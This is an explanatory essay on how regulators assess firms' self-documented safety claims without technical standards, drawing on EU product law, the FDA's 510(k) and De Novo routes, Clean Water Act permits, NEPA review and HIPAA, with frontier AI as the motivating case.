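# How regulators judge self-documented safety claims when no technical standard exists

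## What a regulator can go on when there is no technical standard

Regulators often have to decide whether a product or activity is safe enough before anyone has agreed how to measure its safety. The firm then usually writes the case that its own product or activity is safe, and the regulator judges it. American officials faced this problem with medical devices after 1976, and others have faced it with chemical plants, food factories, offshore platforms and nuclear reactors. Governments now face it with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems that run on them.

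### What a standard does

A technical standard is a published, agreed specification or test method against which anyone can measure a product. It establishes, before the regulator sees the product, how to test it (what to measure, with which equipment, under what conditions) and what result counts as a pass. For example, an inspector who has a standard for the surface temperature of a toaster can measure the temperature and compare it with the limit, without having to judge personally what temperature is safe.

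In the European Union, some standards also have a legal effect. EU product laws mostly state results, such as that a machine must not injure its operator, and leave the engineering open. Harmonised standards fill in the engineering. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised standards*, one of three recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) writes such a standard at the Commission's request, and its reference must then appear in the EU's Official Journal. After that, authorities presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the law until someone shows otherwise, which is called a presumption of conformity.

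KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, called this presumption "no more than a reversal of the burden of proof" in *Caution* (2010). The manufacturer normally bears that burden, so it must produce the evidence and loses if the evidence is not good enough. Once the product meets a harmonised standard, an authority that wants to challenge it needs actual evidence of a violation.

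The model clause for EU product laws, which ETSI's *OJEU Citation EC Checklist* reproduces, limits the presumption to the requirements that the standard covers. KAN found that committees under time pressure had adapted many machinery standards to a new directive in form only, and that some of those standards left a considerable number of the directive's requirements uncovered. The gaps appeared in an annex, but KAN feared that many users did not know about them. A manufacturer who relied on such a standard alone still had to prove that its product met the remaining requirements.

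Harmonised standards are also voluntary. A firm may use another technical solution if it can show that the solution satisfies the law. A firm with no standard to follow is therefore in the same legal position as a firm that chose not to follow an existing one. The assessor (the person or body that judges the claim) has a harder job when no standard exists, because there is no agreed benchmark to compare the firm's solution with.

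### Why standards come late

Without a standard, two firms can test the same property in different ways and report figures that nobody can compare. The regulator has to choose a pass mark and defend it, and the firm cannot know beforehand whether its evidence will be enough. The lack of a standard affects certification most, because certification needs "concrete, measurable norms", according to *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

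The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, shows how long the wait for standards can be. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, gives the dates. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. In the meantime legislators had postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose AI models. It pointed developers to a code of practice, which cannot give them the presumption of conformity.

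Some of the delay comes from procedure. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), over 1,000 experts in five working groups contribute to the AI standards, alongside the national standards bodies. According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), a standard starts with a request from the Commission and must then go through technical work in a joint committee, an enquiry, a formal vote by the national bodies, and citation in the Official Journal.

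With a new technology, the methods of measurement may be too immature to standardise, however quickly a committee works. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, noted that AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science.

Failures may also be too rare to learn from. A chemical plant with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster each year has about a 97% chance of going thirty years without one, and its record would then look the same as that of a far safer plant. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), a study of American rules on food, chemicals and pollution, notes that there is no simple laboratory test for the safe handling of chemicals.

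Finally, firms hold much of the knowledge that a committee needs, and that knowledge differs from firm to firm. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote safety rules for fruit juice, a narrow trade, it said that no two processors used the same ingredients, technique and plant. Among AI developers, Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas".

### A self-documented safety claim, taken apart

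When there is no standard to test against, the regulator instead receives a self-documented safety claim, a statement that a product or activity is safe enough, supported by evidence that the firm produced or chose. For example, a factory that cooks chicken pieces for supermarkets might set its own cooking temperature. Its safety claim would have four parts.

- The claim: the chicken that leaves the factory is safe to eat.
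- The argument: bacteria are the main hazard, enough heat for long enough kills them, and every piece passes through an oven that supplies that heat.
- The evidence: a laboratory study of the chosen time and temperature, a year of oven logs, and tests on sample packs.
- The assumptions: the oven's probe sits at the coldest point, cooked meat never touches a surface that held raw meat, and shoppers keep the packs cold.

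The claim could be false even if every item of evidence here is genuine. A year of perfect logs is weak evidence if the probe sits in the hottest corner of the oven. The argument covers only bacteria, not metal fragments or allergens. The factory also chose the temperature, the laboratory and the packs.

A safety case is the formal version of such a document in industries like nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it in nearly the same way, into objectives, arguments, evidence, and a scope that includes the assumptions. Two of the paper's conditions also apply to the chicken factory. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the firm argues otherwise, and the firm's claim must concern an outcome. "We tested with the best available methods" doesn't meet the second condition, because it describes what the firm did and not whether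 the product is safe.

### Three legal arrangements

The same document carries different weight depending on when the law makes someone read it.

Where approval is required before use, the firm may not start until the regulator agrees. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, Canada required each fish processor to get official approval of its food safety plan before putting it into effect. The firm bears the burden of proof, because a regulator who remains unconvinced can withhold approval.

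Other laws let the firm go ahead, provided it keeps its documents and shows them on demand. The FDA looked at fish processors' plans during inspections instead of approving them in advance. EU product law generally requires a manufacturer to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the product goes on the market and to hand over the relevant parts when an authority gives a reason for asking. The firm still has to prove its case, but only once it is asked, and people are using the product in the meantime. In practice, the regulator therefore has to work out which firms to ask.

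Self-attestation requires the least of the firm at the outset. The firm signs a statement that it meets the requirement, and the regulator accepts the statement without checking it first. An official who doubts the statement must find evidence that it is wrong, so in practice the burden of proof shifts to the regulator. American workplace safety rules include an element of self-attestation, since firms that handle highly hazardous chemicals certify their own operating procedures every year.

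In practice, regimes mix these arrangements. An EU manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and keeps the supporting file, and for some products an outside body must first examine the product or the firm's quality system. Coglianese and Lazer list four considerations that bear on how early a regulator should step in. The case for stepping in early is stronger when the criteria for an acceptable plan are vague, when firms are strongly tempted to obscure their data, and when the regulator has expertise to share. The fourth consideration, which is often decisive, is how much money the regulator has. They attribute the difference between the two countries' fish rules to the FDA being poorer than its Canadian counterpart. Where no standard exists, the criteria are nearly always vague, so the argument for prior approval is strong, but each approval also takes more skilled labour than a check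 against a standard would.

### The information problem

Whatever the arrangement, the firm knows more about its product than the assessor does, and it gains from approval. Coglianese and Lazer treat this as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for relying on someone who has better information and different interests. A firm's expertise is most valuable for finding hazards that an outsider would miss, but those are also the hazards it can omit from its documents with the least risk of being caught. It can omit them without writing anything false, and it has most reason to do so when they are expensive to fix.

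A firm may also prefer not to find out. Coglianese and Lazer give an example with figures. Suppose a safety study has a 10% chance of revealing a change worth $1 million to the firm. On average the study is worth $100,000, and the firm will commission it if it costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that the study reveals a hazard whose removal benefits only the public, and that the regulator then makes the firm spend $2 million on removing it. The expected value becomes

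0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000,

and the firm does better without the study even if the study is free.

They propose requiring the study itself and penalising firms that skip it. A firm compares E(M) − C, the expected payoff from acting on the study minus the study's cost, with −P, the expected penalty for not doing one. If the study in the example costs $50,000, P has to exceed $150,000 for the firm to do it. P is an expected value, so if the regulator catches one evader in ten, the fine itself has to exceed $1.5 million. If a regulator acts only on hazards that firms volunteer and doesn't require them to look for hazards, firms have a reason to look less.

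### Making firms plan: management-based regulation

Management-based regulation turns that remedy into a general method. The law requires firms to study their risks and plan for them, but lets them choose how. Coglianese and Lazer contrast it with rules that prescribe equipment, which work when firms resemble one another and their technology is stable, and rules that prescribe a measurable result, which work when the government can measure it cheaply. When neither condition holds, as is often the case for products without a technical standard, they see a strong case for regulating the planning.

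The chicken factory is subject to a rule of this type. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant lists what could contaminate its food, identifies the points in production where it can control those hazards, and sets a limit for each point. It must also write down how it will monitor the limits and what it will do if it breaches one, and keep records. Inspectors may read the plan and the records, but the plant doesn't need approval for its plan.

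The main attraction of letting firms write their own safety plans is that the people who know most about the risks make the decisions. The main danger is that firms "go through the motions", in Coglianese and Lazer's phrase, or leave awkward hazards out of the plan. The early inspection figures they collected give some grounds for worry. The USDA reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44, in 42 cases because the hazard analysis was incomplete. The 47 made up less than 1% of all plants, so the rate elsewhere could have been different. The USDA had inspectors in every plant continuously, but they were equipped to check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought that reviewing every plant in depth might take up to five more years. The FDA visited fish processors once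 a year and looked at one product line. In about half of the cases that line was not running, so the inspector had only the paperwork to go on.

Food nevertheless seems to have become safer. Salmonella in the USDA's samples fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, and illness from seven common bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after comparisons do not rule out other causes. Massachusetts, which made firms plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals, credited its law with part of a large fall in toxic emissions, but many nearby states without such a law also did better than the national average. Requiring firms to plan may well improve an industry as a whole, but this gives limited reassurance to an assessor reviewing one firm's plan, which may still omit the hazard that matters.

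Demanding "good management" does not solve the assessor's problem either, because the conditions that prevent a standard for the product also make good management hard to define. Massachusetts asked firms to make a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find alternatives to toxic chemicals, which leaves an inspector little to enforce. The US Environmental Protection Agency listed eight subjects that a chemical plant's operating procedures must cover, from first start-up to equipment inspections. Such a list is easier to check, but each added item leaves firms less of the freedom that justified the approach.

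The assessor therefore has to judge the substance of the claim, and the work falls into a natural order:

1. Choose the acceptance test, the question that takes the place of compliance with a standard, such as "is it as safe as an existing product?"
2. Read the argument, and look for hazards and assumptions that the firm has left out.
3. Test the numbers, and ask whether they would look any different if the product were unsafe.
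4. Check that the documents are true.
5. Decide, and keep watching once the product is in use.

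## Comparing a new product with an old one: medical devices after 1976

An assessor who has no standard can ask whether a new product is as safe as one that people already use. This acceptance test requires an existing product (the predicate) and a way to compare the two, but no absolute measure of safety. The FDA has judged most new medical devices this way since 1976, although Congress had planned to rely on technical standards.

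### The missing performance standards

Before 1976, American firms could sell most medical devices without prior review. Pressure for a law grew after several products harmed patients. By 1975, reports had linked the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, to at least 16 deaths, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review by an expert body that advises the US government. In the Medical Device Amendments of May 1976, Congress told the FDA to sort every type of device into three classes.

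- Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, would need only general controls, for example registration and good manufacturing practice.
- Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, would also have to meet a performance standard, which could cover the device's construction, testing and measured results.
- Class III devices, such as heart valves, would need premarket approval, in which the FDA examines evidence that the individual device is safe and effective.

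A firm with a new device in one of the two lower classes had to send the FDA a notice, called a 510(k) after a section of the law, at least 90 days before selling it. The FDA then decided whether the device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale when the law passed. If so, the new device was placed in the same class and had to meet the same requirements. Congress intended those requirements to include a performance standard for every Class II device, so the comparison did not have to establish safety by itself.

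The FDA wrote almost no performance standards. O'Reilly (2019), in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?*, attributes this mainly to a lack of funding. As a junior lawyer at Procter & Gamble, O'Reilly helped negotiate the 1976 text for the device industry. The negotiators saw the 510(k) notice as a "temporary bridge" and assumed that Congress would pay for the staff to write Class II standards. Congress didn't, and the notice became the main route to market. Until 1990, a firm could also start selling if the FDA had not acted within 90 days.

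The cut-off date gave firms a reason to ship early. In May 1976 Procter & Gamble sent a few cases of hospital gowns and drapes from Memphis to a warehouse 38 minutes away, across the Mississippi state line, so that they would count as "old" devices. The shipment was lawful but was no evidence that the products were safe, and products with no better evidence of safety became the benchmark for later ones.

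Lack of staff also influenced the FDA's decisions. The Institute of Medicine found that the agency tended to call devices equivalent because any other decision made more work. FDA staff would then have had to review a full application for premarket approval or formally move the device to a lower class. An assessor in that position has a reason to accept a weak comparison even when the firm has been honest.

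In 1990 Congress gave the FDA an alternative to performance standards, called "special controls." These could include a performance standard, guidelines, patient registries or monitoring after sale, and the FDA could choose whether to impose any. In 2016 they covered only 15% of Class II device types, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*. Meanwhile 510(k) had become the main route to market, used for about 98% of the devices that need any review before sale, according to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (2014).

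### How a 510(k) decision works

Congress left "substantially equivalent" undefined in 1976, and in 1990 it wrote the FDA's working definition into law. *The 510(k) Program* (2014), an FDA guide for firms and reviewers, breaks the decision about equivalence into steps. One of its examples is a knee implant with a new coating.

1. Find a predicate. The firm names a device that is lawfully on sale and does not need premarket approval. Here it names a knee implant with a different coating.
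2. Compare the intended use. Both implants have the same one. If the older implant had no coating, the answer might be different, because coated and uncoated implants attach to the body in different ways.
3. Compare the technology, including materials, design and energy source. The new coating has a different chemical profile, so the two implants differ.
4. Ask whether the difference raises a different question of safety or effectiveness. A reviewer would want to know whether the body tolerates the coating and whether it affects how firmly the implant holds. Both questions applied to the older coating too, so the comparison can go on.
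5. Examine the evidence. The FDA decides whether the test methods are acceptable, and then whether the results show that the new implant is as safe and effective as the old one. The firm may borrow test methods from a hip implant that already has the new coating, if it can give scientific reasons why they suit a knee.

Step 4 identifies new hazards that a comparison would miss. For example, a laser can dissect an embryo, as mechanical tools already do, but its heat could harm the embryo, a risk nobody had needed to consider with mechanical tools. The FDA would therefore find the laser not equivalent.

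A device can also fail at step 2 when the firm changes its claim but leaves the device mostly unchanged. The FDA gives the example of a surgical device that it had cleared for destroying heart tissue, which the manufacturer then wanted to sell as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The earlier clearance covered whether the device could destroy tissue safely, but not whether destroying tissue in a complicated pattern would stop the irregular heartbeat or what other damage that might do. The FDA therefore required premarket approval.

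Firms may not use a "split predicate", which means matching a new device's intended use to one older device and its technology to another. Without this rule, a firm could combine two safe products into a comparison that neither supports.

Under a 1997 law, reviewers may also request only the minimum information they need to decide on equivalence, and must consider the least burdensome way for the firm to provide it. Firms usually don't have to submit clinical data.

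The FDA seldom finds that a new device is not equivalent to an older one. Between 1976 and 2009 it did so for only 1 to 4% of each year's notices, according to the Institute of Medicine. About 15% of the Class II and III devices it decided on in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 had new technology, and it cleared 99.5% of those. The FDA normally asks for missing data before it refuses a notice, and some notices lapse when the firm doesn't respond, so these figures don't prove that reviewers were lax. In 2015 the FDA found equivalence in 85% of the notices it accepted for review, according to the Congressional Research Service. Still, because almost every applicant passes, an outsider learns little about any one device from its clearance.

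### How a chain of predicates drifts

Once the FDA has cleared a device, it can serve as the predicate for the next one. Device D may be equivalent to C, C to B, and B to a device from before 1976, although nobody has compared D with the original. Firms needed a chain that led back to a pre-1976 device until Congress dropped that requirement in 1990.

Small differences can add up along such a chain. Suppose that a device fails in 2% of patients, and that each comparison is too coarse to detect a failure rate one-tenth higher than the predicate's. If every generation is worse by that amount, the failure rate after ten generations is

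2% × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 5.2%,

and all ten comparisons would have found the devices equivalent. Devices can also improve along a chain, and the FDA does clear devices that are safer than their predicates. But comparing each device only with the last one does not prevent a slow decline.

Mistakes are also hard to undo. Each clearance binds the FDA as a precedent unless the agency rescinds it or takes the device off the market. The FDA must accept any lawfully marketed device of the right type as a predicate, so flawed decisions "become embedded", as the Institute of Medicine put it. A recall by the manufacturer, the usual kind, does not by itself disqualify a device as a predicate.

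Many chains also began with a device that nobody had tested for the FDA. After 1976, expert panels helped the agency classify the devices then on sale, but they considered types of device and did not assess the safety of individual products. The Institute of Medicine found that clearances commonly rested on a predicate whose safety and effectiveness had never been individually evaluated.

Surgical mesh, a screen that surgeons implant to reinforce weak tissue, shows how much a device category can expand. Kessler and Phillips (2010), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, recount that three panels recommended a performance standard for it. The FDA put mesh in Class II but didn't prioritize writing the standard. Over 34 years it cleared 547 mesh devices for nearly every medical specialty, and the category grew from metal and polymer screens to include absorbable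 materials. The Congressional Research Service lists mesh among the devices that have caused severe injuries and deaths. The count of clearances doesn't show how many of the 547 were harmful, or whether a standard would have kept the harmful ones off the market.

Metal-on-metal hip implants had an even weaker check. They belonged to Class III, the high-risk class, but the law let older Class III types, and new devices equivalent to them, use 510(k) until the FDA formally called for premarket approval. The FDA had more than 170 such types to deal with in the late 1970s. In 2009, 26 device regulations still awaited final action, and the hips were among the types left over. About 500,000 American patients received one, and many recipients worldwide were seriously harmed and needed another operation. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, cites the hips as a case where people did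 not fully appreciate the differences between successive versions. The FDA's delay mattered at least as much, because Congress had meant comparison to be only a temporary test for Class III devices.

### The Institute of Medicine's verdict and the replies

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine whether 510(k) protected patients as well as it could. The committee concluded in 2011 that the process was, with some exceptions, "not intended to evaluate the safety and effectiveness of medical devices". It reasoned that a clearance shows only that a device is as safe and effective as its predicate, so the value of the clearance depends on whether anyone has shown the predicate to be safe. The Supreme Court had accepted a similar reading in *Medtronic v. Lohr* in 1996. The committee did not think 510(k) was worth further investment and wanted the FDA to gather the information needed to design a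 replacement, which Congress would then enact.

The committee saw no public-health crisis involving American devices, and it thought that long use in clinics gave some confidence in the older ones. However, it found that the data on devices in use were too poor to show how much harm the devices caused, so the lack of a visible crisis is weak evidence of safety.

The FDA kept the 510(k) process. In December 2011 it published a draft guide to the steps, and FDAnews' *FDA Devises Flow Chart to Guide 510(k) Evaluations* (2011) reported that concerns about the future of 510(k) seemed to be over. In the final version, the FDA maintained that safety and effectiveness underlie every 510(k) decision. It explained that its reviewers rely partly on an earlier determination of reasonable assurance of the predicate's safety.

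The two bodies meant different things by that assurance. The FDA had determined which controls each type of device needed, while the committee was asking whether anyone had examined the individual predicate. The FDA's answer is also incomplete for Class II, because general controls are by legal definition not enough to make a Class II device reasonably safe, yet the FDA had imposed nothing more on most Class II types.

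Kessler and Phillips had defended the 510(k) process in a paper for the committee's workshop. They argued that it was a reasonable response to the lack of standards and money, and only one of many controls. In their view, dangerous products either failed to reach the market or were soon found and removed, thanks to an extensive system for reporting problems. The committee's finding about poor data weakens that claim. They were more convincing in noting that most firms now compare their devices with recent predicates, which critics who focus on 1976 tend to overlook. Shapiro also considered substantial equivalence the right approach for most devices.

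O'Reilly had negotiated for the industry but came closer to the committee's view. Reviewers could establish that two devices were both six inches long and made of red vinyl without learning whether either was safe. O'Reilly wrote that if the aim had been to admit only safe and effective devices, "we sadly failed". According to O'Reilly, device makers lobbied hard against the committee's recommendations, and in 2012 Congress told the FDA to withdraw guidance that drew on them.

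Reforms since then have mostly focused on the choice of predicate. In 2018 the FDA proposed steering firms towards newer predicates, and considered publishing a list of devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old. It changed its mind after public comments. An old implant may have years of safety data that a new one lacks, whereas recent software is more likely to have modern protection against hackers. The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) instead advised firms to look at a predicate's test methods and how it had performed in use. In March 2026 the FDA still labelled this document a draft, "not for implementation". BioWorld reported in January 2024 that some in the industry found a parallel draft on evidence for implants excessive.

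Substantial equivalence remains the legal test in 2026. The FDA's current priorities include devices for which a close predicate may be hard to find. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency plans to finalise guidance on AI-enabled devices and surgical robots, and to draft advice on generative AI. The FDA has also asked for comments on a "competency-based approach" to generative AI devices, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

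### De Novo: how one decision becomes a rule

Under the 1976 law, a new device with no predicate, meaning no similar device to compare it with, fell automatically into Class III, even if it posed little risk. Its manufacturer had to seek premarket approval or persuade the FDA to reclassify it. According to O'Reilly, FDA reviewers first handled such devices by expanding the 510(k) process into a small approval process of their own, and Congress later accepted the practice. This route is called De Novo.

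In a De Novo request, the firm must show that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective. At first a firm could apply only after the FDA had found its device not equivalent to any predicate, but since 2012 firms have been able to apply directly. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type in Class I or II. For a Class II type, it also writes special controls based on what it has learned about the risks. A second firm with a similar device can then file a 510(k) notice naming the first device as its predicate, but it must also meet any special controls.

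The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) gives a recent example of a decision that became a rule for a whole class of devices. The FDA first placed software that analyses images of the gut from a swallowed capsule camera in Class II in December 2023. On 30 November 2026 it published the special controls as a regulation, covering risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. Software that predicts how tissue will respond after ablation went through the same two steps over the same three years.

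De Novo fixes two weaknesses of the older system. First, the chain of comparisons starts with a device that the FDA has examined, and every later device must meet the same requirements whichever predicate its maker chooses, which limits how far devices can drift from the original. Second, De Novo produces some of the rules that the FDA failed to write after 1976. Kessler and Phillips noted that most existing special controls had come from decisions to classify or reclassify a device.

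However, the FDA writes the rule after seeing very few products, perhaps only one, so controls that suit the first firm's design may overlook the hazards of a rival's. The first firm also pays for evidence that helps its competitors, since a clearance brings no exclusive right to sell. O'Reilly regards De Novo as a form of premarket approval with less stringent evidence requirements.

### When a comparison is sound

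A comparison can justify no more confidence in the new product than the predicate deserves. It works best when the predicate has a long and well-recorded history in the same use, the differences are few, and experts know how to test their effects. The coated knee implant comes close to meeting these conditions. As the differences grow, the firm should have to supply more evidence, and at some point the assessor learns more by judging the new product on its own. The same limits apply outside medicine, such as when AI developers compare one model with another, as the EU's code of practice allows.

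Several signs suggest that an assessor should not rely on a comparison:

- Nobody can produce evidence about the predicate itself. A past clearance shows that the predicate resembled something else, so the assessor should ask for test results or a record of use.
- The predicate has a poor record. The FDA advises firms to search its databases for injuries, malfunctions and recalls that stem from the design. If an infusion pump's batteries often fail and cause serious injuries, the next manufacturer should choose a different predicate or explain how its own pump avoids the problem. (For infusion pumps, the FDA also recommends a safety case.)
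- The firm compares features when the concern is an outcome. Two devices can have the same shape and material and still fail at different rates.
- The new product could fail in a way that the old one could not, as with the heat of the embryo laser.
- The chain is long, and each firm has tested its device only against the one before. The assessor can ask for a comparison with the last ancestor that someone tested thoroughly. In the ten-generation example above, comparing the last device directly with the original would reveal that the failure rate had more than doubled.

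## Deciding what is reasonable case by case: pollution permits and data security

When a product has no predicate, or none good enough to rely on, a law can tell an official or a court to decide whether the firm has done what is reasonable in its own circumstances. Britain's ALARP test for industrial risk ("as low as reasonably practicable") works this way, and American law uses similar tests for water pollution and data security. American courts also review environmental impact statements case by case, but they judge the care that went into the document, not the merits of the project.

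### "Best professional judgment" in pollution permits

Under the US Clean Water Act, a factory needs a permit to discharge pollutants into a river. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes national discharge limits for whole industries, and a permit writer, usually a state official, applies them to each plant. Where no national limit exists, the permit writer must set one using "best professional judgment". The EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010) gives the example of a pesticide factory that discharges a pesticide that its industry's limits don't cover.

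The permit writer picks a model treatment technology and works out what a plant using it could achieve. The firm may then meet the resulting limit in any way it likes. For toxic pollutants, the model is the "best available technology economically achievable". The governing rule, 40 CFR 125.3, appears in eCFR's *Criteria and Standards for the National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System*. It tells the permit writer to consider which technology suits that type of plant, anything unique about the applicant, and six factors:

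- the age of the equipment and facilities
- the process that the plant uses
- the engineering aspects of applying each control technique
- changes to the process
- the cost of achieving the reduction
- environmental effects other than on water, including energy use

The permit writer must consider every factor, but courts leave the weighting to the agency. The cost has to be affordable, but nobody has to show that the benefits exceed it. The permit writer does not consider the river's condition at this stage, because separate limits protect water quality and whichever limit is stricter applies.

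### A power plant in New Hampshire

A state law required Public Service of New Hampshire (PSNH) to install a scrubber at Merrimack Station, its coal-burning power plant, to wash mercury and other pollutants out of the smoke. The pollutants end up in the wash water, which the national limits for power plants did not yet cover. PSNH chose a chemical treatment system for the water and had nearly finished building it by the time EPA ruled on it. EPA's regional office noted in its *Determination of Technology-Based Effluent Limits for the Flue Gas Desulfurization Wastewater* (2011) that it didn't have to accept the system just because it was already there.

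PSNH and EPA disagreed about whether to add a biological stage, in which microbes remove selenium and nitrogen compounds. PSNH gave three reasons for leaving it out, and EPA rejected them all.

- PSNH said that the selenium would be insignificant in the river. That was irrelevant to a test based on technology.
- It said that most of the selenium would be in forms that are easy to remove, but cited no source. Its own forecast also counted against it. PSNH expected 9,000 micrograms of selenium per litre after treatment, which is within the range that other plants had recorded *before* treatment.
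- It said that a technology needs five years of operation to count as proven. The law sets no such minimum, and five power plants were already removing selenium this way.

EPA then went through the factors. The plant's age was no obstacle, and the new stage would not interfere with generating electricity. It would increase the treatment system's electricity use by 4.4% and its solid waste by 0.5%. Chemical treatment alone would cost about $889,000 a year and remove 16,900 pounds of pollutants. With the biological stage, the cost would be $1,654,000 and the system would remove 639,900 pounds. The extra cost per extra pound is

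($1,654,000 − $889,000) ÷ (639,900 − 16,900) ≈ $1.23,

compared with $52.60 a pound for chemical treatment alone. This calculation treats a pound of one pollutant like a pound of any other, however toxic, and EPA used its cost-per-pound figures only as supporting evidence. Its main point was that PSNH could afford the extra stage, since the company was profitable and was already spending $430 million on the scrubber system.

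EPA also considered evaporating the wastewater, at a total cost of about $4,162,000 a year, but could not tell whether this would work at Merrimack. PSNH later installed an evaporation system. EPA's *Revised Draft Permit NPDES Permit No. NH0001465* (2014) reflected a new judgment that the plant should stop discharging scrubber wastewater altogether, which meant that the "best available technology" for the plant had changed in less than three years.

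### From a technology to a number

The permit writer still has to turn the chosen technology into a limit. Merrimack's scrubber was not yet running in 2011, so EPA used several years of data from two similar plants owned by Duke Energy. Its manual recommends this calculation:

daily limit = long-term average × (99th percentile of daily values ÷ mean of daily values)

Suppose plants with the model technology average 10 micrograms of selenium per litre, with a standard deviation of 6. If the readings follow a lognormal distribution, which has many low values and a few high ones, the ratio in brackets is about 3.1 and the daily limit is 31 micrograms. A plant that performs like the model plants would exceed that limit on about one day in 100. More erratic data produce a looser limit, so a permit writer who uses figures from a badly run plant will set the limit too high.

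A permit for the Chemours chemical plant in North Carolina shows how much the choice of data matters. The plant had contaminated groundwater with PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals. Neither EPA nor the state had set a binding standard for them, but a court order required Chemours to treat the water and remove at least 99% of three indicator chemicals. According to the *Fact Sheet NPDES Permit No. NC0090042* (2022), the state's Department of Environmental Quality first calculated limits from the company's own figures. Chemours expected the untreated water to contain an average of 64,300 nanograms per litre of one chemical, PFMOAA. The draft limit was 640, about 1% of that.

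Critics objected that the company had the technology to discharge less, according to WUNC's *Chemours draft wastewater permit will allow for discharge of large amounts* (2022). The draft had in effect set the limit at the court order's minimum. After public hearings, the department examined operating data from another treatment system at the site and cut the PFMOAA limit to 320 nanograms for the first six months and to less than 20 after that, which corresponds to removing about 99.97%. North Carolina DEQ (2022) attributed the change to public comments and its further review of the data. An appeal followed, and a downstream water utility joined it to seek protective limits, according to WWAY's *CFPUA intervenes in Chemours permit appeal, seeks protective discharge limits*.

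### How much permits vary

Permit writers with the same evidence can reach different decisions. GAO's *Water Pollution* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, examined 1,407 permits for municipal sewage works. One plant's permit allowed about 775 times as much mercury as another's, though the plants were of similar size. The strictest and loosest zinc limits came from the same state.

These limits came from state water-quality standards, not from best professional judgment, so they are only indirect evidence. Some of the variation is legitimate, because a large river dilutes more than a small one. But GAO also found that EPA's regional offices responded differently to the same evidence. Officials in Boston thought one or two worrying samples might justify a limit, while those in Dallas generally ordered more monitoring, for up to five years. Permit writers who use best professional judgment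 share a national list of factors but often have no numerical standard to start from, so their decisions may well vary as much.

Such differences can also lead the stricter regulator to relax its limits. EPA (2021) training material mentions that dischargers have an economic incentive to look for places with laxer controls. In 1995 a Pennsylvania firm challenged its arsenic limit because the state's standard was 2,500 times stricter than the one in New York, where its discharge flowed. Pennsylvania replaced the limit with a monitoring requirement and later adopted the looser standard.

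### The "hard look" at environmental impact statements

Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required US federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as licensing a nuclear plant. No standard defines how much environmental harm is acceptable, and the law does not require the agency to choose the least harmful option. The agency that wants to approve a project is also responsible for the statement, and since 2023 the law has let the project's sponsor prepare it under the agency's supervision.

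In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), a federal appeals court in Washington made the duty enforceable. The Commission's rules required an environmental statement with each reactor application, but its hearing boards did not have to consider environmental issues unless someone raised them. The court said this made "a mockery of the Act". It required the Commission to weigh environmental costs itself at each important stage. Later courts asked whether an agency had taken a "hard look" at the effects. The Supreme Court said in 1989 that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

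Judges can apply this test without being engineers because they can see whether an agency ignored an obvious effect, a serious alternative or a critic's evidence. They are much less able to tell whether a long technical analysis is right, and an agency that expects a lawsuit has a reason to make its analysis longer.

The Supreme Court narrowed the review in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The federal railway regulator had written a statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court found that it did not adequately cover the extra drilling and refining that the line might cause. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, although three of the eight justices gave narrower reasons. The majority held that the regulator did not have to study the effects of separate projects, and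 that courts must defer to an agency's choices about scope and detail that fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". A flawed statement can justify overturning an approval only if there is reason to think that a better one might have changed the decision. Agencies now have less reason to pad their statements, but courts are less likely to correct a statement that defines its subject too narrowly.

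### "Reasonable and appropriate" data security

The Security Rule under HIPAA, a 1996 American health law, requires health insurers, most healthcare providers and their contractors to adopt "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards for electronic patient records. The standard is flexible because methods of attack change quickly and a measure that suits a hospital chain may be too expensive for a village clinic. Each organisation must consider its size and capabilities, its technical infrastructure, the cost of security measures, and the likelihood and seriousness of the risks.

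The rule starts from a risk analysis that the organisation writes itself. Some safeguards are mandatory, and others are "addressable". For an addressable safeguard, such as encrypting stored records, the organisation decides whether the measure is reasonable in its case. If it decides the measure is not, it must write down why and adopt an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable. The Department of Health and Human Services usually sees this reasoning only when it investigates a breach or complaint, or carries out an audit.

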